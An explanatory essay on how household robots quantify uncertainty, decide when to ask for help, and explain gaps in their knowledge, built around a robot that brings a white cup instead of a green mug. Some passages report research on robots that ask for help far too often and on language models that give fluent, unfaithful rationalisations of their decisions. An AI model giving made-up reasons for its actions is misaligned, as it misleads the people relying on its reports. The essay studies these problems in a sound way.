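Disagreement between captions shows that something is wrong, but captions can also agree on a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, the first three captions of an object included an air vent and a shop sign, and closer frames showed a dark-framed window. The score fell from 0.853 to 0.311, and the new description was correct. In another example, the object was a bicycle rack. The extra frame was clearer, but the model described it as a phone booth with a sliding glass door. The score still fell, from 0.891 to 0.822, and the final description was a phone booth.

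The mislabelled mug can have the same problem. If its handle faces the wall in every frame, all the captions may read "a small green bowl", and u will be as low as for a real bowl. More frames from the same side will lower u further. Only a person or a view from a new angle can correct the entry.

The researchers tested whether the score predicts errors on questions about single images. On three question sets, a randomly chosen correct answer had a lower score than a randomly chosen wrong one in 85, 75 and 76 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. In the paper's own table, an older score, EigenScore, does better on all three sets when a system uses it to decide which questions to decline, although the paper claims the best results for its new score. Because the test used single images, it does not show how well the score finds wrong captions across several views.

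The mug in the cupboard has no score because no frame shows it, so there are no captions to compare. The robot still depends on its record that it has never seen inside the cupboard to identify this gap.

### From a score to an error rate

An object with a score of 0.11 ranks as more doubtful than one at −1.18, but the score does not show how often the robot will be wrong if it goes ahead. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

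KnowNo compares options by the probability of a single letter rather than of a whole plan, because language models give longer sentences lower probability regardless of meaning. The model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with the options labelled A to E, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score f.

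To calibrate the system, the researchers collected 400 scenarios and marked the right option in each. For every scenario they computed κ = 1 − f, using the f of the right option, so a large κ means that the model rated the right option as unlikely. To keep the right option at least 85 per cent of the time, the robot sorts the 400 values from smallest to largest and takes q̂, the value in place ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with f ≥ 1 − q̂. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, or none, it asks for help.

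The method works by a counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than q̂ is therefore at least 341 in 401, just over 85 per cent, and whenever that happens the right option survives. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off, so that the guarantee holds with 99 per cent probability for the one calibration set it has.)

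The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives the right option low probabilities during calibration, which makes q̂ large, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. Its plans still succeeded 87 per cent of the time, but the system asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent with the stronger PaLM-2L.

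### Two bowls and a microwave

In their main example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Metal could damage the microwave or start a fire. The following numbers are made up. Let q̂ be 0.70, so the cut-off is 0.30, and let the model give these probabilities:

| Option | Probability | Survives at 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | Yes |
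| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.38 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.06 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.03 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.01 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. A robot that always took the most probable option would have correctly picked the plastic bowl, but only by a small margin. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and its probability had risen to 0.93, only one option would have remained and the robot would have acted.

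Raising the target changes the set. For a target of 95 per cent, the robot takes the 381st value. If that value were 0.95, the cut-off would be 0.05 and the plastic bowl in the sink would also stay in the set. The robot would then offer a choice that nobody intended, since the person who set the target only wanted fewer errors.

### What the guarantee covers

The 85 per cent is an average over scenarios. A robot could meet it while failing every request that involves a closed cupboard, as long as such requests made up less than 15 per cent of the total. The figure also applies to the plan, not to its execution. In a test in an office kitchen with a target of 85 per cent, KnowNo's plans were right 87 per cent of the time, but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects,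 that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers faithfully.

The green mug violates the first assumption because the text would leave it out, listing only a white cup, a kettle and two plates. "Bring the white cup" might receive a probability of 0.90 and be the only option to pass the cut-off, so the robot would bring it without asking. Calibration could in principle cover missing objects. If the text left out an object in some of the 400 scenarios, the right answer in those would be "an option not listed here". The model would often give that answer a low probability, so the cut-off would fall and the robot would ask more questions, even about requests it understood.

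The counting argument also holds only if the new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones. *When Environments Shift*, a 2026 paper on safe planning, warns that the standard guarantee may fail when the surroundings change, and describes robust versions that tolerate changes up to a size fixed in advance. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary causes of such changes, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators. It adds that a robot's successive measurements resemble each other, so they are not independent.

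*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a problem outside robotics, a simple bound on how much a guarantee can weaken when the scenarios change. If the new scenarios differ from the old by ρ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, a guarantee of 1 − α falls to 1 − α − ρ at worst. Suppose nine in ten of a household's requests are like those in the calibration set and one in ten is of a kind that the set never contained. Then ρ is 0.10, and a guarantee of 85 per cent falls to 75 per cent at worst, though an owner cannot easily find out what ρ is for her household.

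Ren and colleagues imagine a robot that builds its calibration set by interacting with its user at home. Labelling 400 single-step scenarios took about an hour and a half, and labelling 400 multi-step ones took about four hours, so the robot would first have to ask its user many questions to learn when it needs help.

### Asking too often

KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of the kitchen trials, compared with 81 per cent for a simpler method with the same plan success. In a multi-step task, sorting toy food by a simulated person's preferences, KnowNo asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. The tasks were ambiguous by design, which raises these figures. Much of the later work tries to make robots ask less often while keeping the guarantee.

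Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the right action. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) add a penalty when both the right action and a wrong one score above the cut-off, in proportion to how far the highest-scoring wrong action exceeds it. They tested a small model on a grid of squares, with missions such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. At a 95 per cent target, the model needed help at every step without fine-tuning, at 12.7 per cent of steps with ordinary fine-tuning, and at 9.7 per cent with the added penalty.

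Their results also show what a stricter target costs. The figures below are for the model with the added penalty:

| Target (%) | Steps with a question (%) | Missions with no question (%) | Missions planned correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.0 | 92.2 | 97.0 |
| 90 | 4.4 | 70.3 | 97.6 |
| 95 | 9.7 | 49.8 | 98.7 |
| 96 | 13.3 | 38.3 | 99.0 |

Per hundred missions, the last row has two more successes than the first and 54 more missions with at least one question, or about 27 more interrupted missions for each additional success. Questions came at one step in eight, but most missions have several steps, so most were interrupted. Wang and colleagues also tried the model, without recalibrating it, on 80 missions in a different grid with traffic cones and toy cars. It planned 98.1 per cent correctly, so a change of surroundings does not always break the guarantee, at least when the types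 of mission stay the same.

A robot may also ask the wrong kind of question. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that predicts what each of ten candidate movements would lead to, describes the outcomes in words, and adds the option "none of the above". It then uses conformal prediction to narrow the list. If one outcome remains, the robot carries out that movement. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, none of its movements would work, so it asks the person to guide the arm by hand. KnowNo has no equivalent of this last case because it assumes that the robot can carry out any step in the plan.

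How often the robot asked for clarification depended heavily on how Yuan and colleagues obtained the probabilities. When the model reasoned step by step before scoring the outcomes, it rated almost everything as ambiguous, and with some ways of forming the set the robot asked close to 100 per cent of the time. The model did better when it listed what the person might have meant, estimated how likely each meaning was, and scored the outcomes under each. In a task with two bins for a cup, the robot then asked mostly when the instruction did not make clear which bin to use. Wu and colleagues found similar over-caution in their tests with AbstainEQA.

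A robot can choose the right plan and still fail to complete the task. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem in networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements. It uses complete runs of a task to calibrate when the robot calls an expert, so a dropped mug counts as a failure even if the decision to pick it up was correct.

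### Comparing expected costs

A single target counts all errors equally, whether the robot brings the wrong cup or microwaves a metal bowl. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures have different consequences. The robot can also compare those consequences directly.

Let C be the cost of an error. Suppose the chance of an error is 0.30 if the robot acts at once, 0.10 if it first takes another look, which costs 1, and 0.03 if it asks, which costs 2. The units could be minutes of the owner's time, and all the numbers are made up. The expected costs are 0.30C for acting, 0.10C + 1 for looking and 0.03C + 2 for asking:

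| Cost of an error | Act | Look again | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.12 | Act |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | Look again |
| 20 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 2.60 | Ask |

Acting and looking are equally good when 0.20C = 1, or C = 5. Looking and asking are equally good when 0.07C = 1, or C is about 14.3. So the robot should act when C is below 5, look when it is between 5 and 14.3, and ask when it is higher.

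The owner asked for a cup, preferably the green mug. If a white cup is only a small disappointment, C may well be below 5, in which case the robot was right to bring it without asking. Even if the decision was reasonable, the robot should still mention the gap in its knowledge when she asks why. If she had asked for the green mug because her medicine was in it, C would have been much higher and the robot should have asked.

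The chance of error after another look depends on the type of gap. Looking again helps with a mug that the camera saw badly, but not with two bowls that the robot already sees clearly or a cupboard that it cannot open. In those last two cases, the chance of error stays at 0.30 and looking has an expected loss of 0.30C + 1, which is always worse than acting. The robot should then choose between acting and asking, and asking becomes the better choice at about C = 7.4. Looking again is even worse when a mug looks like a bowl from every reachable angle, because the robot will become more confident in its mistake.

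The robot can also look first and ask only if it is still in doubt. Suppose that after looking it is still in doubt in 20 per cent of cases, with an error rate of 40 per cent in those cases and 2.5 per cent in the rest, which matches the overall rate of 0.10. If it asks in the doubtful cases, its chance of error falls to 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.026. Looking and asking add an average of 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 to the total, which at C = 20 comes to 1.92, compared with 2.60 for always asking.

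This works only if the robot is in doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If it asked in a random 20 per cent of cases, its chance of error would be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.086 and the total would be 3.12, worse than looking and never asking. A measure like u therefore has to separate wrong entries from right ones, which is harder than just falling as captions accumulate.

More information helps a robot only if it could change what the robot does. *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025) applies this rule to a robot that searches its memories of earlier visits before it searches a building. The robot stops recalling and sets off once further memories could not change which area it will search next. By the same rule, a robot has no reason to ask its owner about the cupboard if it will bring the white cup whatever she says.

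### The cost of interrupting someone

The comparison above sets the cost of a question at 2, but the cost depends on when the robot asks. An owner standing in the kitchen can answer in a few seconds, but if she is on the phone upstairs, she has to break off, work out which cupboard the robot means, answer, and find her place in the conversation. If this interruption adds I to the cost of asking, looking and asking cost the same when 0.07C = 1 + I. With I = 3, the robot should ask only if an error costs more than about 57, four times the earlier figure.

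Researchers have mostly set the penalty for asking a question by assumption. Yuan and colleagues count a clarifying question as one step of human effort, the same as one step of guiding the arm, on the grounds that talking is easier than guiding. *ESearch-R1* (2025) penalises the robot's movement more heavily, which favours questions when the alternative is a long search. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) weighs the penalty for a question against its expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty. If the mug is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards, the uncertainty is two bits. Asking which cupboard it is in would remove both bits, and asking whether it is to the left of the sink, where two of the cupboards hang, would remove one.

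*Ask When It Pays* penalizes more informative types of question more heavily, because it aims to measure how well a robot finds things on its own, and a good answer gives away more of the solution. That makes sense for a benchmark, but at home it would discourage the questions that save the owner time. She would probably rather answer one question that settles the matter than three easy ones that narrow it down.

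None of these penalties for asking is based on measurements of how much people mind being interrupted. The experiments on robots that ask too often counted questions but did not record how much each one burdened the person who answered. That burden may also grow with repetition. An owner who has answered ten questions before lunch may start to say yes without listening, and then the guarantee also fails, because it assumes faithful answers. Until someone measures this in homes, a designer has to guess how heavily to penalize an interruption or let the owner decide.

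Often the robot can avoid interrupting the owner by bringing the white cup now and asking about the cupboard the next time she is in the kitchen with her hands free. It can also use the answer for later requests. At C = 4, asking reduces the expected loss from errors by 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 per request, which does not justify a question that carries a loss of 2. But if the mug normally stays in that cupboard and she asks for it twice, the total reduction is 2.16, which is more than the loss from asking.

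## Wording an explanation that contains a gap

When the owner asks about the green mug, the robot can draw on its decision, the records that led to it and perhaps a score for how doubtful each record is. She wants a sentence or two, so the robot has to pick out the few facts that would help her.

### What the answer should contain

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) reports an online survey of 33 people from academic institutions about a robot that helps in a kitchen. Each scenario described something unexpected, such as the robot opening the dishwasher before picking up any cups. Participants rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5. Naming only the action scored about 1.5, and naming only the overall goal scored about 1.6. Giving the key facts behind the decision, for example that the robot cannot open the dishwasher with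 its gripper full, scored 4.4. Listing the robot's beliefs at length scored 3.9, and listing its intentions scored 3.3.

By these ratings, "because you asked for a cup" would be nearly useless to the mug's owner, and an inventory of the kitchen would be worse than one relevant fact. But none of the six explanations mentioned anything the robot did not know. The reason for including a gap is practical: it gives the owner something she can check or fix. A full answer about the mug has five parts:

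- **The decision:** "I brought the white cup."
- **The belief behind it:** "It was the only cup I knew of."
- **The source of that belief:** "I saw it on the draining rack just now."
- **The gap:** "I have never seen inside the cupboard left of the sink."
- **What would have changed the decision:** "If I had known that the green mug was in there, I would have brought it."

She can use the source to judge the belief, since a sighting a minute ago deserves more weight than a guess. From the last part, she learns which fact the robot could have used. Without it, she might tell the robot that the kettle has moved, which is true but would not get her the mug.

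The full answer takes about 20 seconds to say. She is already holding the white cup, so the robot can leave out the decision and say "I have never seen inside the cupboard left of the sink, so I didn't know whether the green mug was there." It can save the rest for her next question.

### Four answers about one mug

The robot could word its answer in at least four ways:

| Version | Answer | What the owner can do with it |
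|---|---|---|
| Confident | "There is no green mug in the kitchen." | Believe it and be misled, or reject it without knowing what went wrong |
| Vaguely hedged | "I might be mistaken, but I don't think there is a green mug." | Be careful, without knowing what to be careful about |
| Percentage | "I am 70 per cent sure that there is no green mug in the kitchen." | Decide whether a search is worthwhile, but not where to start |
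| Specific gap | "I found no green mug where I have looked, but I have never seen inside the cupboard left of the sink." | Open that cupboard, or tell the robot what is in it |

The vague hedge "I might be mistaken" adds little because it is true of everything the robot says. If the robot also attaches it to an answer about the fridge, the owner cannot tell which of the two answers to check.

A percentage does let her compare answers if the robot is well calibrated. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), estimated success rates were the most informative when people had to predict whether a robot would succeed. Many participants also asked for more examples of failures, and others asked what the robot could sense or how it coped with different surroundings.

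The same confidence figure can also describe different situations. The robot might be 70 per cent sure because it has seen the whole kitchen through a poor detector, or because it has seen everything clearly except the inside of one cupboard. The owner would have to search the whole room in the first case but only open the cupboard in the second.

The specific answer is longer, and it depends on the robot having identified the right gap. If the mug is on the open shelf with the label "bowl", the answer sends her to the wrong place even though it is true. Adding a rough probability can improve the answer when checking takes effort. If the robot says only that it has never looked in the attic, she might not climb up there, but she might if it adds that the mug is probably there.

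### Reasons made up afterwards

A language model can write all four answers without consulting the robot's records. *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) warns that when a system produces the robot's deliberation and its explanation in the same step, the explanation may be a fluent rationalisation, unconstrained by what the system retrieved or verified. For example, the model might say that the robot chose the white cup because it was closer. Even if the cup was closer, its distance may have played no part in the decision.

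Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish whether a robot's stated reasoning is functional, meaning that producing it improves the robot's performance, from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the robot arrived at its action. They studied a family of driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. An annotator judged the reasoning of two versions in 200 driving scenes, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The extra training often brought the planned path closer to an expert's even when the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. This shows that good driving is weak evidence for a good explanation, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning had no influence on the path, and only one person made the judgements.

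Foutter and colleagues then propose five consistency checks. The scene description must fit what the camera recorded, the justification must fit the description, the chosen manoeuvre must fit the justification, and the path must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. With R = 1 for a passed check and R = 0 for a failed one, the score for the whole trace is the product

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

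so a single failure makes it zero. A faithful explanation always scores 1, but a score of 1 does not guarantee faithfulness. A robot could describe the kitchen correctly, give a sensible reason for the white cup and bring it, while in fact following a habit of taking whatever is nearest.

To detect that, someone has to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes too. In one example from Foutter and colleagues, the stated reason for a car's lane change is that a fallen tree blocks the road. If the tree is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane once they edit the tree out of the image.

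This test is easier for a robot with an explicit world model. It can copy the model, add "the green mug is in the cupboard" to the copy, and run its planner on that copy. If the new plan is to fetch the green mug, the missing entry affected the decision, and the robot has also worked out the fifth part of its answer. If the new plan is still to bring the white cup, the robot should not give the missing entry as the reason for its choice.

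Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, argue that every explanation simplifies, so a robot should put less weight on accuracy than on giving an explanation that both sides find plausible in the situation. This works for deciding how much detail to give, but it is a poor guide to content. For example, "The mug was in the dishwasher" is highly plausible in most kitchens, but a robot that has never looked in the dishwasher should not say it. Papagni and Koeszegi recognise that a plausible explanation can rest on a false premise, and they want users to be able to question it. Questioning helps only if the robot answers from its records instead of inventing a second plausible story to support the first.

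### Tracing a belief to its source

Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, describe a way to produce answers from records. Their robot, a Baxter with two arms, arranges objects on a table. It stores observations and general rules in a logical language in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. When someone asks about a belief, the robot traces it in four steps:

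1. It finds the rules whose conclusion matches the belief.
2. It fills in the conditions of each rule with actual objects and checks whether its other beliefs support them.
3. It adds each supported rule, with its conditions, as a branch of a tree that has the original belief at the root.
4. It repeats the process for each condition until no further rule applies.

In one example, a green can stands on a white block, and a person asks why the robot did not pick up the block first. The root of the tree is "the robot did not pick up the white block at step 0". Under one rule, the robot cannot pick up an object that is below another, and the robot believes that the block was below the can. That belief came from an observation, where the branch ends. The robot inserts the observation into a sentence template and replies, "Because I observed the green can on the white block at step 0."

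Mota and Sridharan tested the method on 400 questions about real scenes and 400 about simulated ones, comparing the facts in each answer with a list of expected facts. For "why not" questions about real scenes, the answers included every expected fact, and 96 per cent of the facts in them were expected. When the researchers removed some rules the robot had learned, its answers included only 69 per cent of the expected facts. A robot that lacks a rule can therefore give an incomplete explanation of a decision even when it has recorded the decision in full.

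Tracing why the robot did not fetch the mug would require rules about what the robot knows, because the examples that Mota and Sridharan give end in things the robot observed. The root of the trace would be "the robot did not fetch the green mug". One rule would be that the robot cannot fetch an object whose position it does not know. Another would be that an object's position stays unknown while the robot has not seen it and has not inspected every likely place. The branch would end at the entry for the cupboard's interior, marked as never seen. Without that entry, the trace would stop at "I don't know where the green mug is", which is less useful to the owner.

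The method can also hide the robot's uncertainty. The Baxter's software turns any high-probability observation into a fact that the robot treats as certain. The robot misjudged spatial relations about 15 per cent of the time, yet an explanation built on a misjudged relation would still begin "Because I observed". If the robot stored the original probability with each fact, it could say "I think I saw" when the probability was lower.

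### Checking assumptions as the robot works

Belief tracing starts from a question, but a robot can also monitor its assumptions all the time, as Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2024) propose in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. The designers list the assumptions built into the robot's decision-making software, such as that the gripper can reach every object, and write a small program called a checker for each one. While the robot works, each checker uses sensor data to score how well its assumption holds. A statistical model trained on earlier runs converts the scores into a probability that the task will succeed.

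Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot that arranges nine coloured blocks on a table. Early in one run, the robot reported a success probability of about 0.05 and listed five violated assumptions. It then reported that the probability would have been 0.75 if one of them, "setup grippable", had held. To get this figure, the software reversed the output of the checker for that assumption and reran the statistical model. A few steps later the assumption did hold, according to the paper, and the estimate rose to about 0.75.

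A person can see from this kind of output, but not from a bare list, which of five problems matters most. In the mug example, one checker could test whether the robot has inspected every kitchen cupboard in the past week. The robot might then report, to use made-up figures, that its chance of bringing the preferred cup was 0.30 and would have been 0.85 if it had inspected them all.

The second figure may be misleading, because the model learned only which violated assumptions tend to accompany failure. If hard-to-grip blocks usually came with a cluttered table, making the blocks easier to grip might help much less than the figure suggests. The model learned from 47 runs, and Cao and colleagues tested it on 19. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

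Cao and colleagues judged the explanations themselves, without a user study, and they note that they already knew what labels like "setup grippable" meant. An outsider might also have noticed that the later explanation still lists "setup grippable" as violated, although the accompanying text says it had become satisfied. Checkers cover only the assumptions a designer thought of. If nobody wrote a checker for unopened cupboards, the robot could report that all its assumptions hold and then hand over the white cup.

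Belief tracing and checkers both fill fixed sentences with stored facts, which sounds stiff. A language model could make these sentences more natural if it were only allowed to rephrase them. The software would then have to confirm that the new sentence still included the place, the source and the gap, and that the model had not added a reason.

### Six places where doubt can get lost

The owner can misunderstand even a correct sentence. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes communication about doubt as a loop with six parts: the robot's uncertainty, its ability to express this, the person's ability to understand what it expresses, her own uncertainty, her ability to express that, and the robot's ability to understand her.

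The mug conversation could go wrong at several points. The robot might not register that it has never seen inside the cupboard, or might register it and still say "there is no green mug." If it does mention the cupboard, the owner might think it is complaining about the door. She may be unsure whether she put the mug back but sound certain when she says "it should be in there." The robot might then store her guess as a fact.

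Leusmann and colleagues offer the loop as a way to organise research and report no experiment. They treat the robot's uncertainty as directly measurable from the accuracy of its predictions. This is optimistic, since a mislabelled mug can have a high confidence score in every view. Besides speech, they list facial expressions, gestures, tone of voice, lights and projected images as ways to express doubt. They also caution that people may find a robot uncanny if it imitates human signs of doubt too closely.

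### Slow arms and hesitant voices

Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built a robot that showed doubt only through its movements. It was a mechanical arm with an electromagnet that picked up puzzle pieces as a person described them in German. The robot interpreted the speech word by word and updated the probability that the person meant each piece. Its confidence, c, was the difference between the two highest probabilities. It moved faster when c was high, and before picking up a piece it waited

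3 × (1 − c) seconds

for the person to object. If it gave one piece a probability of 0.90 and the next 0.05, c was 0.85 and it waited just under half a second. With 0.50 and 0.40, c was 0.10 and it waited 2.7 seconds. A second version of the robot always moved at the same speed and waited 1.5 seconds. Both versions changed course when the person corrected them.

Twelve students watched videos of both versions and, after each piece, rated the robot's confidence from 1 to 7. Hough and Schlangen discarded one student's ratings because he had not followed the instructions. When the robot varied its speed and waiting time, the ratings correlated with its internal confidence at 0.73, compared with 0.40 for the other version. The observers could therefore tell roughly how doubtful the robot was, as well as whether it was in doubt.

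The experiment gave the signal favourable conditions. The researchers had asked the students to look for confidence, and the students had nothing else to do. In a kitchen, the owner might think the arm was slow because the pan was heavy or the battery was low. The 88 ratings for each version also came from just 11 people watching the same eight clips. The movement showed only how unsure the robot was, not why. An observer had to work out from the scene whether the robot had misheard a word or confused green with blue, which its camera software often did.

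Hesitation in speech is even easier to misread. Chen and Yao (2026), in *To 'errr' is robot*, showed 63 people videos in which a humanoid robot answered a person's requests and questions, sometimes fluently and sometimes hesitantly. In a memory test, participants were more likely to remember the hesitant answers as refusals. Another 59 people listened to the same conversations as exchanges between two humans and showed the same bias, with no detectable difference in size.

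If the robot says "um, I haven't looked in that cupboard", its owner may therefore remember that it didn't want to look. Hough and Schlangen's observers took slowness as a sign of doubt, but they were rating confidence, whereas Chen and Yao tested what people remembered of the answer. A listener can learn from a pause that something is wrong, but she has to guess the reason, so the robot should then say what the problem is.

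A robot with a screen can show gaps in its knowledge that would take many words to describe. It could display a floor plan with the places it has never seen in grey and places it has not visited for a week in a paler colour. The owner would see at once that the robot has never seen inside the cupboard or under the stairs. Papagni and Koeszegi cite studies in which people preferred explanations that combined words and pictures. Most of this research was on computer programs rather than robots, though, and people can prefer a format without understanding the explanation better. The map would show every gap with equal emphasis, so the robot would still have to point out the one that affected its decision.

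| Channel | What it conveys well | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Which fact or place is missing | Little, but listening takes time and attention |
| Number | How likely an error is | Where the error might be |
| Hesitant speech | That something is wrong | Whether the robot is unsure or unwilling |
| Slow movement | How doubtful the robot is as it acts | What the doubt is about |
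| Map or screen | Where the robot has not looked | Which gap affected this decision |

### What a robot guide dog said about obstacles

A person who cannot see the screen or the slow arm depends on words. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, reported an experiment with a four-legged robot that guided people along a corridor with chairs and pedestrians. A camera detected obstacles, and a language model turned the detections into spoken comments of at most eight words. Of the 12 participants, two were blind or visually impaired and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each of them walked two routes under three conditions:

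| Condition | What the comments covered | Interval (seconds) | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | Objects in the latest camera frame | 3 | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | The same, plus the robot's planned path | 3 | 3.74 |
| More frequent | The planned path, plus objects in the last four frames | 2 | 3.26 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the second and third conditions was statistically significant. Those conditions differed in how often the robot spoke and how many camera frames it used, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern, but none of the differences remained significant after correction. Participants said it helped to hear about an obstacle and then how the robot would move around it.

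None of the conditions had the robot say what it could not detect, although its detector did not recognise walls or support beams and some participants had minor collisions with them. One example comment from Young and colleagues is "Person left 4.7m. Continue forward, path clear ahead." The detector could support only the narrower claim that it had found no other obstacles of the kinds it knew. This is the closed-world assumption again, and here it could lead the listener to walk into a wall or beam. Before setting off, the robot could have said, "I can tell you about chairs and people, but I can't detect walls."

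The two blind or visually impaired participants liked that the robot sounded definite. One said that it "wasn't guessing", and the other that its comments made her feel safe. They valued the absence of vagueness, and a robot can also be precise about its limits. "I can't detect walls" and "I have never seen inside that cupboard" are as definite as "chair on the left". Young and colleagues did not test sentences like these, so their study does not show whether such sentences would lower a user's trust.

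### How many gaps, when, and for whom

A household robot has hundreds of gaps in its knowledge, and many of them pass the replanning test. A robot that knew the green mug was in the fridge, the attic or the garden shed would have made a different plan, so it also has to consider how likely each place is. Suppose it estimates a probability of 0.50 that the mug is in the unseen cupboard, 0.20 that it is in the dishwasher, 0.04 for the study and 0.01 for the shed. These total 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 covers everything else, such as a broken mug or one that the robot has mislabelled. Mentioning the cupboard covers two-thirds of the 0.75, and adding the dishwasher brings this to 93 per cent. The robot should therefore mention one or two gaps and offer the rest if she asks.

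Papagni and Koeszegi recommend wording answers according to the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should say what they believe to be true, give neither too much nor too little information, stay relevant and be clear. Listing four unseen places gives too much information. "There is no green mug" is clear, relevant and short, but it breaks the maxim about truth.

Surprise is a useful guide to when an explanation is wanted. In the kitchen survey, Wang and colleagues also asked participants how surprised they were and whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, so someone with a 50 per cent chance of wanting an explanation would have a 77 per cent chance if she were one point more surprised.

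Wang and colleagues turn this into a simple rule. For each user, the robot keeps a list of which actions she expects to follow which. When its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and then adds it, so it doesn't explain the same thing twice. The rule needs amending for gaps, because after one explanation the robot would treat bringing the white cup as expected and stay silent the next time, even if the reason had changed. On Monday the problem might have been the cupboard, while on Thursday the robot looked inside but couldn't tell whether the mug was green. The robot should therefore track which gaps it has mentioned as well as which actions.

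The robot can mention a gap before anyone asks about it. The owner said she would prefer the green mug, so the robot can predict her surprise and say as it hands over the cup, "I haven't looked for the green mug in the cupboard left of the sink." If she had asked for any cup, she wouldn't need this remark. The robot should state permanent limits, such as being unable to detect walls, before anyone relies on it. Papagni and Koeszegi recommend telling new users what a robot can and cannot do, and assuming they know nothing about it until the conversation shows otherwise.

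Different listeners need different details about the same gap. The owner knows her cupboards and needs only to hear which one the robot hasn't seen. A guest doesn't know whether there is a green mug, so the robot should tell him that the owner has mentioned one but the robot hasn't found it. A technician may want the entry itself, with its date and source. A blind owner may need the cupboard's position relative to where she is standing. In the guide dog experiment, one of the two blind or visually impaired participants found exact distances hard to picture and preferred words like "near", while two sighted participants wanted the numbers. The sighted participants found frequent comments tiring, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not. Two people are too few to set a rule for others, so the robot should let each user choose how much it says.

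## What admitting ignorance does to trust

### Two views of an honest robot

A robot that says "I have never seen inside the cupboard left of the sink" gives its owner information she can act on. The admission may also lower her opinion of the robot, since she might have assumed that it knew her kitchen by now. Experiments have found some support both for the view that such admissions raise trust and for the view that they lower it.

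One view is that admitting ignorance makes a robot look less competent. Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility*, cite several studies in which people rated statements with hedges such as "sort of" and "probably" more negatively than statements without them. Another view is that the admission makes the robot's other statements more credible, because a robot that says when it doesn't know something presumably has grounds for what it does assert.

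The earlier imaginary robot illustrates the second view. It gets 30 of its 100 answers wrong and flags 35, including 25 of the wrong ones. Without the flags, each answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. With them, 60 of the 65 unflagged answers (92 per cent) are right, compared with 10 of the 35 flagged ones (29 per cent). The owner should therefore believe the unflagged answers more than before. But if the robot flagged 35 answers at random, about 70 per cent of the unflagged ones would still be right, and the only effect of the flags would be to make her doubt the robot.

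A robot's owner may think less of it after it admits ignorance 35 times and still make better use of it. It therefore matters whether an experiment asked people to rate their trust or recorded whether they followed the robot, because the two measures often give different results.

### "Huh, I don't know for sure"

In the first experiment by Khemlani and colleagues, 38 students talked through a tablet to a humanoid robot called Lucas. The researchers had recorded all of its responses in advance. A student read out a short problem: if James does regular aerobic exercise then he strengthens his heart, but James did not strengthen his heart, so what follows? The robot offered an explanation, such as that James had a congenital heart defect, and the student said whether they agreed. For half the students, the robot widened its eyes and opened with a remark like "That's easy." For the others, it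 narrowed its eyes, furrowed its brow and said something like "Huh, I don't know for sure."

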